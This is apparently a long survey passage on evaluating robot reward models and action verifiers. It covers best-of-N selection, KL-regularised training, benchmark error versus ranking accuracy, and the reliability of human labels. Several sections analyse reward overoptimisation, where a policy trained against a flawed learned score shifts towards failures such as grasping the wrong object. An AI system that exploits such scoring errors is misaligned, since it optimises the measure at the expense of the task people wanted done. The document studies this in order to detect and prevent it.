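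Whether a very high score indicates high quality depends on how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases. Suppose half the candidates succeed, a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the score is this value plus a random error. A score of 4 can come from a success with an error of 3 or a failure with an error of 4. The table gives the probability that a candidate with a given score is a success, for three error distributions of standard form.

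| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 73% | 62% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and the score adds a random error to that value. A score of 4 then requires an error of 3 on a success or 4 on a failure. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 4 is 33 times rarer than one of 3, so a score of 4 almost certainly belongs to a success. With Laplace errors, each additional unit makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is, so raising an already high score adds no further evidence of success. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is nearly as common as one of 99, so the highest scores are mostly due to error, and picking the top-scoring of N trajectories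 gets closer to picking at random as N grows.

Gui and colleagues prove these three patterns for bounded quality and errors that are independent of it. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, heavy-tailed errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom always eventually caused a decline. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom, which are closer to normal, caused no decline in that range, although in theory one must occur with more candidates. A higher correlation between score and quality delayed and weakened the decline but did not prevent it.

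Robot reward models usually score on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1, so their errors can't be arbitrarily large. But many failed trajectories can still score near the top of the scale. Errors may also depend on a trajectory's quality. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normally distributed but largest for bad candidates, picking the highest-scoring of N candidates does worse than picking at random when N is large enough. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the scores had a rank accuracy of 0.828, which would look respectable in a benchmark.

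The results with real reward models are more reassuring. In 65 pairings of a language task with a reward model, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six, all in code generation. In the worst of these, selecting by score lowered accuracy by 17 points. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted the problem cases almost as well as the paper's own measure of the top scores. However, each question had only 32 answers. An error confined to the top 0.1% of scores hardly shows until there are nearly 1,000 candidates, so a test with 16 or 32 can't rule it out.

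### Training against the score

Training differs from selection because it changes what the policy does. A common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ),

where the sum runs over trajectories τ. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as the new policy favours trajectories that were rare at the start. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

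E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the learned score and β sets the weight of the penalty. Let π* be the starting policy with each trajectory's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and let Z be the total that rescales these products to sum to 1. Substituting r = β log(π* Z / π₀) turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore

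π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β) / Z.

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues) uses the same solution for single actions, replacing r with an action's advantage over the policy's average. In both cases, training shifts probability exponentially towards whatever scores higher. Here λ = 1/β denotes the strength of the optimisation.

Luo and colleagues apply the formula to whole classes of outcome, such as successes and wrong-object failures. When λ is small, the logarithm of an outcome's share grows at a rate of

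E[r | outcome] − E[r],

which is its mean score minus the mean score of all attempts. An outcome thus becomes more common whenever it scores above average. The average has to cover the attempts that the outcome can actually replace. In the stacking task in *CriticHack*, for instance, a wrong-object stack mainly replaces a correct one.

Suppose a drawer policy starts with 20% successes, 15% wrong-object failures, in which the robot opens the wrong drawer, and 65% other failures. The reward model scores both successes and wrong-object failures at 0.6, and other failures at 0.15. The average score is 0.31, so the two outcomes that score above it should become more common. At λ = 3, the weights are 0.20 × e^1.8 = 1.21 for successes, 0.15 × e^1.8 = 0.91 for wrong-object failures and 0.65 × e^0.45 = 1.02 for other failures. After dividing by the sum, successes and wrong-object failures have both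 nearly doubled, to 39% and 29%, and other failures have fallen to 32%.

The formula only redistributes probability among trajectories that the starting policy can produce. Real training also creates new behaviour, so Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation for fully trained policies.

### Reward overoptimisation

In the example above, success rises however strong the optimisation, but a small change in the scores is enough to reverse this. The table compares that example's reward model with one that gives wrong-object failures 0.65 instead of 0.6.

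| Strength λ | Successes (both score 0.6) | Wrong-object failures (both score 0.6) | Successes (wrong object scores 0.65) | Wrong-object failures (wrong object scores 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 29% | 37% | 32% |
| 7 | 53% | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| 20 | 57% | 43% | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 57% | 43% | 10% | 90% |

At λ = 3, the two reward models give similar results. But with the model that scores wrong-object failures slightly higher, the success rate peaks near λ = 7, where the policy's average score reaches 0.6 and successes no longer score above average. As λ increases further, the learned score keeps rising while the success rate falls. This is reward overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as the regime in which a higher learned reward means a lower true one.

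They trace its measurement to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained language models against a learned reward and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable gain is proportional to

√min(K, log M),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M the number of comparisons behind the reward model, leaving out a factor for how many of them are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit very slowly. Doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The law fitted their experiments with language models closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%, but no robot data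 went into it.

The size of a faulty reward's largest error is a poor guide to how much optimising it will reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty rewards in a small model that can be solved exactly. Each overrates outputs by at most 0.9. With the first, which overrates outputs that are rare at the start, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 under stronger optimisation. With the second, which makes its largest error on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the beginning.

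Errors on good trajectories matter more as training goes on. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines a reward that ranks the best outputs in reverse order. Results look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point but collapse as its KL divergence from that point grows.

Some scoring errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps towards higher reward. They find that an output scored below the starting average generally gains no probability. In the drawer example, scoring an attempt 0.2 when it deserves 0 would be a harmless error of this kind. Underrating a mediocre outcome can even help. If the policy often opens the drawer halfway but seldom fully, partial credit for halfway may keep it there for a long time. The proofs cover a simplified setting with one input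 and exact gradients.

A KL penalty can also fail outright when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high score while staying almost identical to the starting policy and being no more useful, because it only has to produce an extremely overrated output occasionally. A bounded score rules this out. The paper also proves that true quality, if it has no upper limit, can grow indefinitely as the penalty weakens, provided that quality and error are independent and both light-tailed. Independence is the doubtful assumption for robots, because a judge that passes wrong-object failures makes its largest errors on one kind of bad attempt.

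### How overall AUROC hides a type of failure

The pairs behind an AUROC, each a success and a failure, can be grouped by type of failure. With w for the share of failures that involve the wrong object, Luo and colleagues write

AUROC(all failures) = w · AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − w) · AUROC(other).

In the drawer example, wrong-object failures make up w = 0.15/0.80 = 0.19 of all failures. The reward model that nearly doubled their rate scores them the same as successes and scores all other failures lower, so its overall AUROC is 0.19 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.91. If wrong-object failures always scored slightly above successes, the first term would drop to zero and the overall AUROC would still be 0.81, but strongly optimising the policy against that score would leave it with 10% successes.

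Robometer was close to chance on the 17% of failures in *CriticHack* that involved the wrong object, so its overall AUROC of 0.850 implies about 0.91 on the others. Adding easy failures to a test set raises the overall AUROC without making the reward model better at telling the drawers apart.

### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a very small average error on the training data does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward lost by following the learned score instead of the best policy. Luo and colleagues cite the result as a reason for caution about how reward models are tested.

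Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one kind of failure, which makes up 0.1% of its training data. The model scores that failure 1 when it should score 0, and it correctly scores the best real attempts 0.9. Its average error on that data is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the learned score will produce the failure every time and earn a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

The argument assumes that the error is averaged over a fixed dataset, that the policy can produce behaviour rarely found in that dataset, and that the optimisation is strong enough to find such behaviour. It shows what can go wrong but does not establish how often this happens.

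The regret has an upper bound if the data cover every kind of trajectory. If each kind makes up at least a share δ of the data and the average error is ε, the error on any one kind is at most ε/δ, and the regret is at most 2ε/δ. But for δ = 0.1%, keeping the regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. Robots can fail in far more than a thousand ways, so δ would be even smaller, and the bound is of little practical use.

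A KL penalty offers some protection against failures that the starting policy rarely produces. If a failure starts at 0.1% of attempts and scores 0.5 more than everything else, it takes an optimisation strength of about 14 to make it half of all attempts. But the penalty keeps the policy close to its own earlier behaviour, which may differ from the reward model's training data, so it does little to hold back failures that are already common. Demonstration datasets contain hardly any wrong-object failures, whereas the drawer policy in *CriticHack* produced them in 14% of its attempts before any training on rewards.

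Another option is to lower the score where data are sparse. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues on rewards learned from comparisons. It shows that a policy trained on the fitted reward without this adjustment can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition.

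## Agreement with human judgements on recorded trajectories

The easiest way to test a reward model is to have it score recorded attempts that people have already judged. This requires no new robot trials, and any number of models can score the same videos. The test measures how closely a model agrees with people about behaviour that existing policies and demonstrators have produced.

### Grading on a five-point scale

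RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues released with RoboReward, has 2,831 examples from 23 sources and 14 types of robot. Models grade each video from 1 to 5 on RoboReward's rubric. None of the original task descriptions in the test set appear in RoboReward's training data. Lee and colleagues published results for 22 models in January 2026. The table shows the mean absolute error for eight of them, along with each model's lowest and highest error on any one source.

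| Model | Overall error | RoboArena only | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.330 | 1.933 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.420 | 1.423 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.300 | 2.070 |
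| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 | 0.600 | 1.250 |

If the correct grades were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a model that always predicted 3 would have an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models had larger errors, and sixteen had errors between 0.8 and 1.2.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data to estimate progress, among other things, makes some very basic errors. It gave a 5 to a video in which a robot arm misses a drawer's handle and the drawer stays shut, and a 2 to a video in which the arm opens the drawer. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the first video, it wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. They suspect that the model fills in what usually happens in such a task when the images are ambiguous.

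GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates how well it grades. It checked the grades of the manufactured failures, so it had already agreed with the labels of those that were kept. This could explain why it beat the larger GPT-5. RoboArena is a fairer test because its grades come from people. GPT-5 mini ranks fifth there, behind both RoboReward models and two Qwen models that had no reward training.

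The overall error gives each of the 23 sources equal weight. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the examples and the only failures that real policies produced, but it counts for 4% of the result, the same as a source with 19 examples. RoboReward 8B has the lowest error on RoboArena too, but its lead over Qwen3-VL 8B, the model it started from, is 0.079 grades there, compared with 0.227 overall. Most of its measured improvement is therefore on manufactured failures.

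### Differences between robots and scenes

RoboReward 8B has the lowest error of all 22 models on nine of the 23 sources, but it comes seventeenth on Austin VIOLA, a set of table-setting and coffee-making tasks. Reward training raised the error there from 0.700 to 1.200 for the 8B model and from 0.600 to 1.933 for the smaller RoboReward model, while Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 0.100. Only 167 of RoboReward's training examples come from this source, which may partly explain the poor results.

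Some scenes are hard for every model. For example, no model got its error below 1.0 on videos of two arms reaching for a towel and unfolding it, filmed from the robot's own viewpoint. The models differ sharply on others. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest error of all (0.395) on Berkeley RPT, a set of picking and stacking tasks, but an error of 1.491 on a set in which the robot pushes and turns objects without grasping them.

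Each of these sources has at most 100 test examples, so small differences between models mean little. But the swings are often more than a whole grade, far larger than the 0.026 gap between first and second place. A laboratory choosing a reward model would learn more from grading a few dozen of its own videos than from the overall ranking.

### Ordering attempts at the same task

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on something closer to what ranking requires. Their recordings from three universities, which also served for the ablations, show failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same tasks. Measured against that order, Robometer's tau of 0.64 compares with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. (The text of the paper gives Robometer 0.66, but the tables agree on 0.64. The size of the test set also varies, from 976 trajectories in the text to 571 in a table.)

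The average again combines very different results. Robometer's tau was 0.87 on an SO-101, a small low-cost arm, and 0.48 on a pair of Koch arms. The average also gives equal weight to six sets that vary greatly in size. Weighting each set by its number of trajectories in the table lowers the three averages to about 0.58, 0.46 and 0.39, so Robometer still leads but looks less accurate.

When Robometer compared two videos of attempts that differed in quality, it picked the better one 82.5% of the time. When the videos showed different tasks and only one matched the instruction, it picked the matching one 97.6% of the time. Telling tasks apart is evidently much easier than judging how well a robot performed one of them.

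Training a reward model on local data can greatly improve its rankings. On RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections in 53 scenes, Robometer's tau rose from 0.44 without further training to about 0.80 after training on data from the same collection. Qwen3-VL 4B reached only 0.10 with the same training, so Robometer's improvement seems to depend on its earlier training on comparisons.

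### Why error and ranking disagree

The two benchmarks put the RoboReward models in opposite orders. The larger model has the lower error on RoboRewardBench, and the smaller one has the higher tau on Liang and colleagues' recordings. They also trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, and it fits neither order:

| Model | Error on RoboRewardBench (lower is better) | Tau on unfamiliar scenes (higher is better) |
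|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Robometer, RoboReward data only | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A model can have a lower error than another but rank attempts less accurately. In an invented example, a person grades three attempts at a task 1, 3 and 5. One model grades them 3, 4 and 5, and another grades them 1, 3 and 3. The first model has an error of 1.0 but ranks the attempts perfectly, so its tau is 1. The second has a lower error, 0.67, but its tau is also only 0.67 because it gives the mediocre and successful attempts the same grade.

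Ties may have lowered tau for the RoboReward models, which can give only five different grades. Robometer gives a continuous score and rarely ties. Error also depends on whether a grade means the same thing in every task, whereas tau compares only attempts at the same task. If a model scores every towel-folding video one grade too high, its error increases but its tau stays the same.

The benchmarks also differ in that most failures on RoboRewardBench are manufactured from successes, while in Liang and colleagues' recordings the robot actually performed the task badly. On RoboArena, where the failures are also real, the two RoboReward models are only 0.04 grades apart, so their apparent reversal may be little more than noise. On the six sets of unfamiliar recordings, the smaller model won three, lost two and tied one.

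Liang and colleagues suggest that larger models do better on RoboRewardBench because it uses five fixed grades and only the final frame. The first reason is plausible, but the second explains less because their own ranking test also uses only the final score. GPT-5 mini's very low tau may also be due to their prompting it with shuffled frames, as GVL does, which is a different task from grading a whole video.

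### Scores that contradict comparisons

A model's grades can also contradict its own pairwise comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2026) had GPT-5 mini grade items (robot videos and answers to questions about them) one at a time and then compare them in pairs. In 20% of the pairs, the item that won the comparison had the lower grade.

Wang and colleagues keep the comparisons and change the grades. They put the items in a group in order from worst to best according to the comparisons, and look for new grades s′ that never fall along this order and stay as close as possible to the old grades s:

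minimise Σ (s′_i − s_i)², subject to s′_1 ≤ s′_2 ≤ … ≤ s′_m.

In the paper's example, four items in this order have the grades 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two grades contradict the order, so the method turns them into a tie by replacing both with their average, 2.5, rounded to 3.

The method removes every reversal from the training data by construction, but the grades can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that if the comparisons agree with the true order, the new grades, before rounding, are at least as close to the true ones as the old grades were. If a comparison is wrong, the method copies the error into the grades.

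Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model agreed with human ratings more closely when it compared items than when it graded them singly. On 1,000 test items, the rank correlations were 0.55 and 0.42. The other models they tested showed the same pattern. These results give some support for trusting the comparisons and fit the earlier argument for learning from pairs, but neither correlation is high enough for the model to replace a careful human grader.

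Most of the improvement came from training on comparisons rather than from correcting the data. The 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly between win, loss and tie in 83.2% of trajectory pairs, against 58.3% for RoboReward 4B, which was trained only to give grades. The same model trained on the uncorrected data reached 82.4%. Correcting the grades reduced the error of its scores for individual trajectories from about 1.07 to 0.96, but only after an extra stage of reinforcement learning on the corrected examples. Wang and colleagues do not report the same extra stage with uncorrected grades, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the correction.

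Of the models compared, RoboReward 8B still graded single trajectories most accurately, with an error of about 0.88. Even after the correction, the new 4-billion-parameter model's grades agreed with its own pairwise comparisons on only 72% of pairs. The ranking from such a model can therefore differ noticeably depending on whether it is asked to grade trajectories one at a time or compare them in pairs.

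In one wrong-object failure that Wang and colleagues present, the robot was told to put an onion in a large pot but moved an egg there and left the onion on the table. Their model gave the correct grade of 1, while RoboReward 4B gave a 4 and RoboReward 8B gave a 5. They picked this case to illustrate their model's strengths, so it shows that this grading error occurs but not how often.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on familiar and unfamiliar robots

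Many uses of reward models require only a judgement of whether an attempt succeeded or failed. Liang and colleagues tested whether reward models could detect failures in 100 attempts by a Franka arm at seven tasks. Thirty attempts succeeded. Of the 70 that failed, half involved irreversible mistakes such as spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early. The models flagged a failure when the predicted progress over time looked inconsistent. Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

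F1 usually combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On that definition, a detector that flagged all 100 attempts would score 0.82 and beat Robometer. Liang and colleagues must have calculated it differently, because VLAC, a model that flags failures too readily, scored 0 on five of the seven tasks. They describe a good score as a balance between catching failures and not flagging successes. Robometer's score ranged from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel. With about 14 attempts per task, its lead over RoboReward 4B may be due to chance.

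*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a larger test of verdicts. Its judge, a model with 27 billion parameters, takes ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, and outputs a probability of success. Chen trained it on 52,598 episodes, including 1,388 from the collection of SO-101 recordings that also supplies one of the test sets. Another test set contains 459 of Liang and colleagues' recordings, from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were not in the training data.

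The table gives AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes passed and the share of failures rejected. Chen used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout.

| Model | Frames from main camera | SO-101: AUROC | SO-101: balanced accuracy | Unfamiliar: AUROC | Unfamiliar: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 0.993 | 95.2% | 0.890 | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, its starting model | 10 | 0.979 | 88.1% | 0.900 | 79.4% |
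| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0.989 | 92.8% | 0.865 | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0.987 | 93.3% | 0.862 | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.978 | 91.9% | 0.861 | 73.9% |
| Robometer | Whole video | 0.777 | 67.7% | 0.818 | 59.8% |

Training on robot data raised balanced accuracy by 7 points on the familiar robot (95% interval 3 to 11). It brought no gain in unfamiliar laboratories, where RoboJev's AUROC was 0.009 lower than its starting model's, with an interval that includes zero. This is consistent with Robometer's gains on RoboFAC, where the training and test data also came from the same collection.

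The drop in accuracy makes the difference between two policies look smaller. If the judge makes the same errors on both, the measured difference in their success rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. RoboJev's J falls from 0.90 on the SO-101 to 0.56 in unfamiliar laboratories, so a true difference of 20 percentage points would look like 18 points on the SO-101 and 11 in the unfamiliar laboratories.

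RoboJev had a higher AUROC than the commercial models, but it also saw more frames, so the scores are not directly comparable. Given only four frames, JEV-27B-VL had an AUROC of 0.880 in unfamiliar laboratories, about 0.015 above the two GPT models. The comparison with Robometer is more informative, since the general-purpose models outperformed it even with four frames, on recordings that Liang and colleagues had collected to test it. The survey of 114 reward methods found the same order using tau.

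Part of Robometer's low balanced accuracy seems to come from its cut-off of 0.5, which evidently separates successes from failures poorly despite a respectable AUROC of 0.818. RoboJev has a milder form of this problem. Its predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by an average of 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 in unfamiliar laboratories, where they were often too low. Chen suggests using labelled local attempts to choose the cut-off, which would correct verdicts that are generally too strict.

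RoboJev also relies on frames from earlier in an attempt. Its AUROC in unfamiliar laboratories fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when it was given only the last frame from each camera.

### How reliable the human labels are

All these results treat the human label as correct. In a third test, Chen used 200 videos from public robot datasets. One person labelled them, and in 65 of them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev got 93.3% of the other 135 right, and the commercial models scored between 92.6% and 94.1%, a difference of at most two videos. These figures leave out the third of the videos that were hardest to judge, but the model will also give verdicts on videos like these when someone uses it on ordinary recordings.

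Chen's video test and RoboRewardBench each relied on one person per example, so neither measured how often two people agree. Dropping the examples that reviewers rejected removes wrong labels from RoboRewardBench, but probably also removes many borderline attempts, which makes the test easier than real use.

Without a measure of human agreement, it is unclear what accuracy a perfect judge would score. If people mislabelled 5% of the trajectories in a test, a judge that was always right would score 95%. RoboJev's 95.2% on the SO-101 could then be as good as the test can measure, and a higher score might only mean that a judge reproduced the annotator's mistakes.

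Human labels also differ in what they measure. RoboRewardBench's rubric scores only the final state, so a robot that knocks over a cup on its way to opening a drawer can still earn a 5. RoboArena's evaluators score attempts they ran themselves and may notice things the camera missed. Tian and colleagues found that human evaluators also penalise unsafe contact and shortcuts that only superficially satisfy the instruction. A model could therefore agree perfectly with labels of final states and still rank attempts differently from a person who cares how the robot got there.

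### Behaviour missing from the recordings

Recorded attempts come from policies that did not train on the score under test. Chen's SO-101 recordings, for example, show seven policies attempting eight tasks. He split the recordings into training and test data by session, so the same policies, with their usual mistakes, can appear in both. Two of the tasks were missing from the robot training data, so they test the score on new tasks, though still on behaviour from existing policies. On those two tasks, RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 92.5%, against 96.3% for both GPT models.

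Once a policy starts to optimise the score, a rare failure can become common, and a fixed test set may not contain that failure. The SO-101 test has 157 failures. If one kind made up 1% of all failures, a random sample of that size would have about a 21% chance of including none and would otherwise typically include only one or two. A judge that marked every failure of this kind as a success would therefore lose almost no measured accuracy.

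More recordings of the same policies would make the estimate for current behaviour more precise, but they would not show what a policy does after training on the score. That requires recordings of the changed policy's attempts, with new human labels. For the same reason, training experiments are needed to test whether a lower benchmark error leads to better policies, and agreement on real recordings does not show how well a judge works on predicted video.

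## Choosing among candidate actions before the robot moves

When an action verifier picks one of several proposed movements, nobody learns what the others would have done. This makes it hard to collect examples of right and wrong choices on a real robot, so many researchers instead train their verifiers on the action an expert took in the same situation.

### How RoboMonkey works

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for OpenVLA, an open VLA that outputs one small movement at a time. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed. The training data come from Bridge V2, a collection of more than 40,000 recordings of a WidowX arm, and require no new human labels.

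For a recorded moment, the policy proposes a set of actions, and clustering reduces them to a few that clearly differ. Every pair of these is compared, and the action with the lower root mean square error (RMSE) from the expert's action ranks higher. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the numbers in the two actions. Repeating the process across the dataset gave 20 million comparisons.

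The verifier, built on the VLM LLaVA-7B, learns from them with a modified Bradley-Terry loss,

L = −log σ( s_W − s_L − α(Δ* − Δ̂)² ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), s_W and s_L are the scores of the winner and the loser, Δ* is the difference between their errors, and Δ̂ is the difference between their scores. The last term makes the scores reflect how much better the winner is. With α = 0.1, it raised the verifier's F1 score on 10,000 comparisons from 0.83 to 0.85. Kwok and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the error directly. The two did about equally well on familiar data, but in unfamiliar scenes the version trained on comparisons picked actions with 6% less error.

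On the real robot, each decision takes four steps:

1. OpenVLA samples five actions.
2. A majority vote among the five decides whether the gripper should be open or closed.
3. A normal distribution fitted to the other six numbers supplies 16 new candidates.
4. The verifier scores all 16, and the arm executes the one with the highest score.

The third step saves time because drawing from a normal distribution takes almost no computation, while each additional sample from OpenVLA requires more computation by a large model.

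### The oracle and the learned verifier

To measure the most that selection could gain, Kwok and colleagues generated 10,000 candidates for each of 1,000 recorded moments and used an oracle to pick the candidate closest to the expert's action. This reduced OpenVLA's action error by 59.3%. A robot could not use the oracle, because it needs the expert's action in advance. A low oracle error shows that a large set contains actions close to the expert's, but it is weak evidence of the policy's quality, since even the closest of about 100 random actions matched the accuracy of OpenVLA's first choice. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) separates the question of whether a set contains good candidates from whether a scoring rule can recognise them.

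The learned verifier reduced OpenVLA's error by 21% when it chose among 64 candidates. The reduction was smaller for two other policies, 8% for CogACT and 5.3% for SpatialVLA.

A lower action error matters only if the robot succeeds more often. In SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real robot set-ups, RoboMonkey succeeded in 47.5% of attempts, 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA alone. Kwok and colleagues tried several candidate counts and reported the best result for each task, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. In *VeriSpace*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran RoboMonkey on the same four tasks, always with eight candidates, and the gain was only 3.5 points, or seven more successes in 200 attempts. RoboMonkey scored 16 points higher than OpenVLA at putting an eggplant in a basket, but 10 points lower at putting a carrot on a plate.

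The largest gain was on a real WidowX arm, in tasks with unfamiliar instructions, objects or distractors. RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of attempts and OpenVLA in 35%. But each system made only ten attempts at each of four tasks, so the 25-point gain is the difference between 24 successes and 14. OpenVLA failed every attempt to put a banana in a yellow basket, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to its confusing the two yellow objects.

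### Distance to the expert's action

RoboMonkey's labels assume that an action closer to the expert's is a better one. This seems to be true on average. *WorldToken* (2026) compares 50 policies trained on simulated kitchen tasks, and those with a lower error against expert actions generally succeeded more often. The link was weaker for single tasks, where the error fell in all 230 comparisons but the success rate rose in some and fell in others. One reason the paper gives is that a recorded action may be only one of several valid ways to approach an object or recover from a mistake.

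Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and a drawer handle, and the expert moved 30 mm to the left to get around it. Moving 30 mm to the right would have worked just as well. Going straight ahead would knock the cup over, but it is only 30 mm from the expert's action, while the move to the right is 60 mm away. A label based on distance from the expert's action therefore ranks the collision above the safe move to the right.

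RoboMonkey's way of generating candidates could make this worse. If some of OpenVLA's five samples pass the cup on the left and others on the right, a normal distribution fitted to all of them may be centred on the cup. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026), which also trains its verifier on closeness to recorded actions, could run into the same problem because it combines eight candidates into a weighted average.

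Distance also doesn't reflect which errors matter. If the handle is a wide horizontal bar, a gripper that arrives 10 mm too far to the side still grasps it, but one that arrives 10 mm too high may miss it, even though both are equally far from the expert's action. Most of a recording shows the arm moving through free space, where almost any candidate would work, so the few moments that determine whether the attempt succeeds make up a small part of the training data.

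### Better information with the same labels

Several later verifiers keep the distance labels but improve other parts of the method. *RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels to train a small verifier to score an action and predict the direction from it to the expert's action. For training, the method adds noise to the expert's action, then creates one action closer to the expert's than the noisy one and one farther away. The verifier learns to rank the noisy action and these two. At run time, it scores the policy's proposals and new candidates created along the predicted direction, so the robot can choose an action the policy didn't propose.

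Dai and colleagues tested RoVer in the simulator CALVIN, where a robot gets five instructions in a row. The average number it completed before failing rose from 3.19 to 3.33 with one policy, from 3.61 to 3.84 with another and from 4.01 to 4.12 with a third. These are again the best results from several settings. For the first two policies, following the predicted direction worked better than adding the same number of candidates at random. Gains were less consistent for the third policy, which outputs chunks of movements, of which RoVer scores only the first. Dai and colleagues say that relying on distance to the expert is a limitation of their method.

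Zhao and colleagues argue that verifiers working from ordinary images miss small spatial differences that decide whether a grasp succeeds. VeriSpace adds a depth map, which gives each point's distance from the camera. Before scoring an action, it locates the objects involved and describes how they are arranged now and how they should be when the task is done. VeriSpace raised OpenVLA's average success rate in SIMPLER from 37% to 55%, and its success rate at stacking cubes from 28% to 62%. Without the depth map, the average success rate was only 42%.

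VeriSpace trains on the same kind of label as RoboMonkey, so the labels can't have been the main obstacle in this test. A better verifier doesn't help every policy equally. With π0-FAST, a stronger policy, VeriSpace added only 3.5 points and made no difference to stacking. With OpenVLA, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 32 raised VeriSpace's result only from 55% to 56%, a levelling-off expected from the best-of-N calculation.

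*E-TTS* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) works with policies that output a plan or other intermediate reasoning before they act. It samples several pieces of reasoning and several actions for each. An off-the-shelf VLM scores the reasoning, taking recent images and choices into account, and a verifier trained on distance labels scores the action. E-TTS multiplies the two scores, so a good action based on a bad plan gets a low score. If no pair scores high enough, the VLM describes what is wrong, and the policy tries again with this feedback added to its instruction.

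Scoring both the reasoning and the actions raised the E-CoT policy's average success on three SIMPLER tasks from 6.7% to 39.8%. Scoring only the reasoning gave 30.6%, and scoring only the actions gave 26.4%, the same as RoboMonkey with that policy. The action verifier may have had an advantage over RoboMonkey's because it was trained partly on data from SIMPLER.

### Labels from success and failure

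A verifier can also learn from how attempts ended. *Steering Your Generalists* (2024) introduced V-GPS, which ranks candidates with a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from an action. According to the paper, V-GPS significantly improved performance in simulation and on real robots, but it has limited ability to handle completely new objects and instructions because its training data came from only two kinds of robot.

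Two later teams found that base policies did worse with V-GPS than without it. Kwok and colleagues saw this with OpenVLA both in SIMPLER and on the real arm, where it succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts with V-GPS and 14 of 40 without. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of 1 point with OpenVLA and 3.5 points with π0-FAST, or two and seven attempts in 200. These differences are small, and both teams were comparing V-GPS with a verifier of their own. The results are good evidence that V-GPS didn't help in these set-ups, but weak evidence that it did harm.

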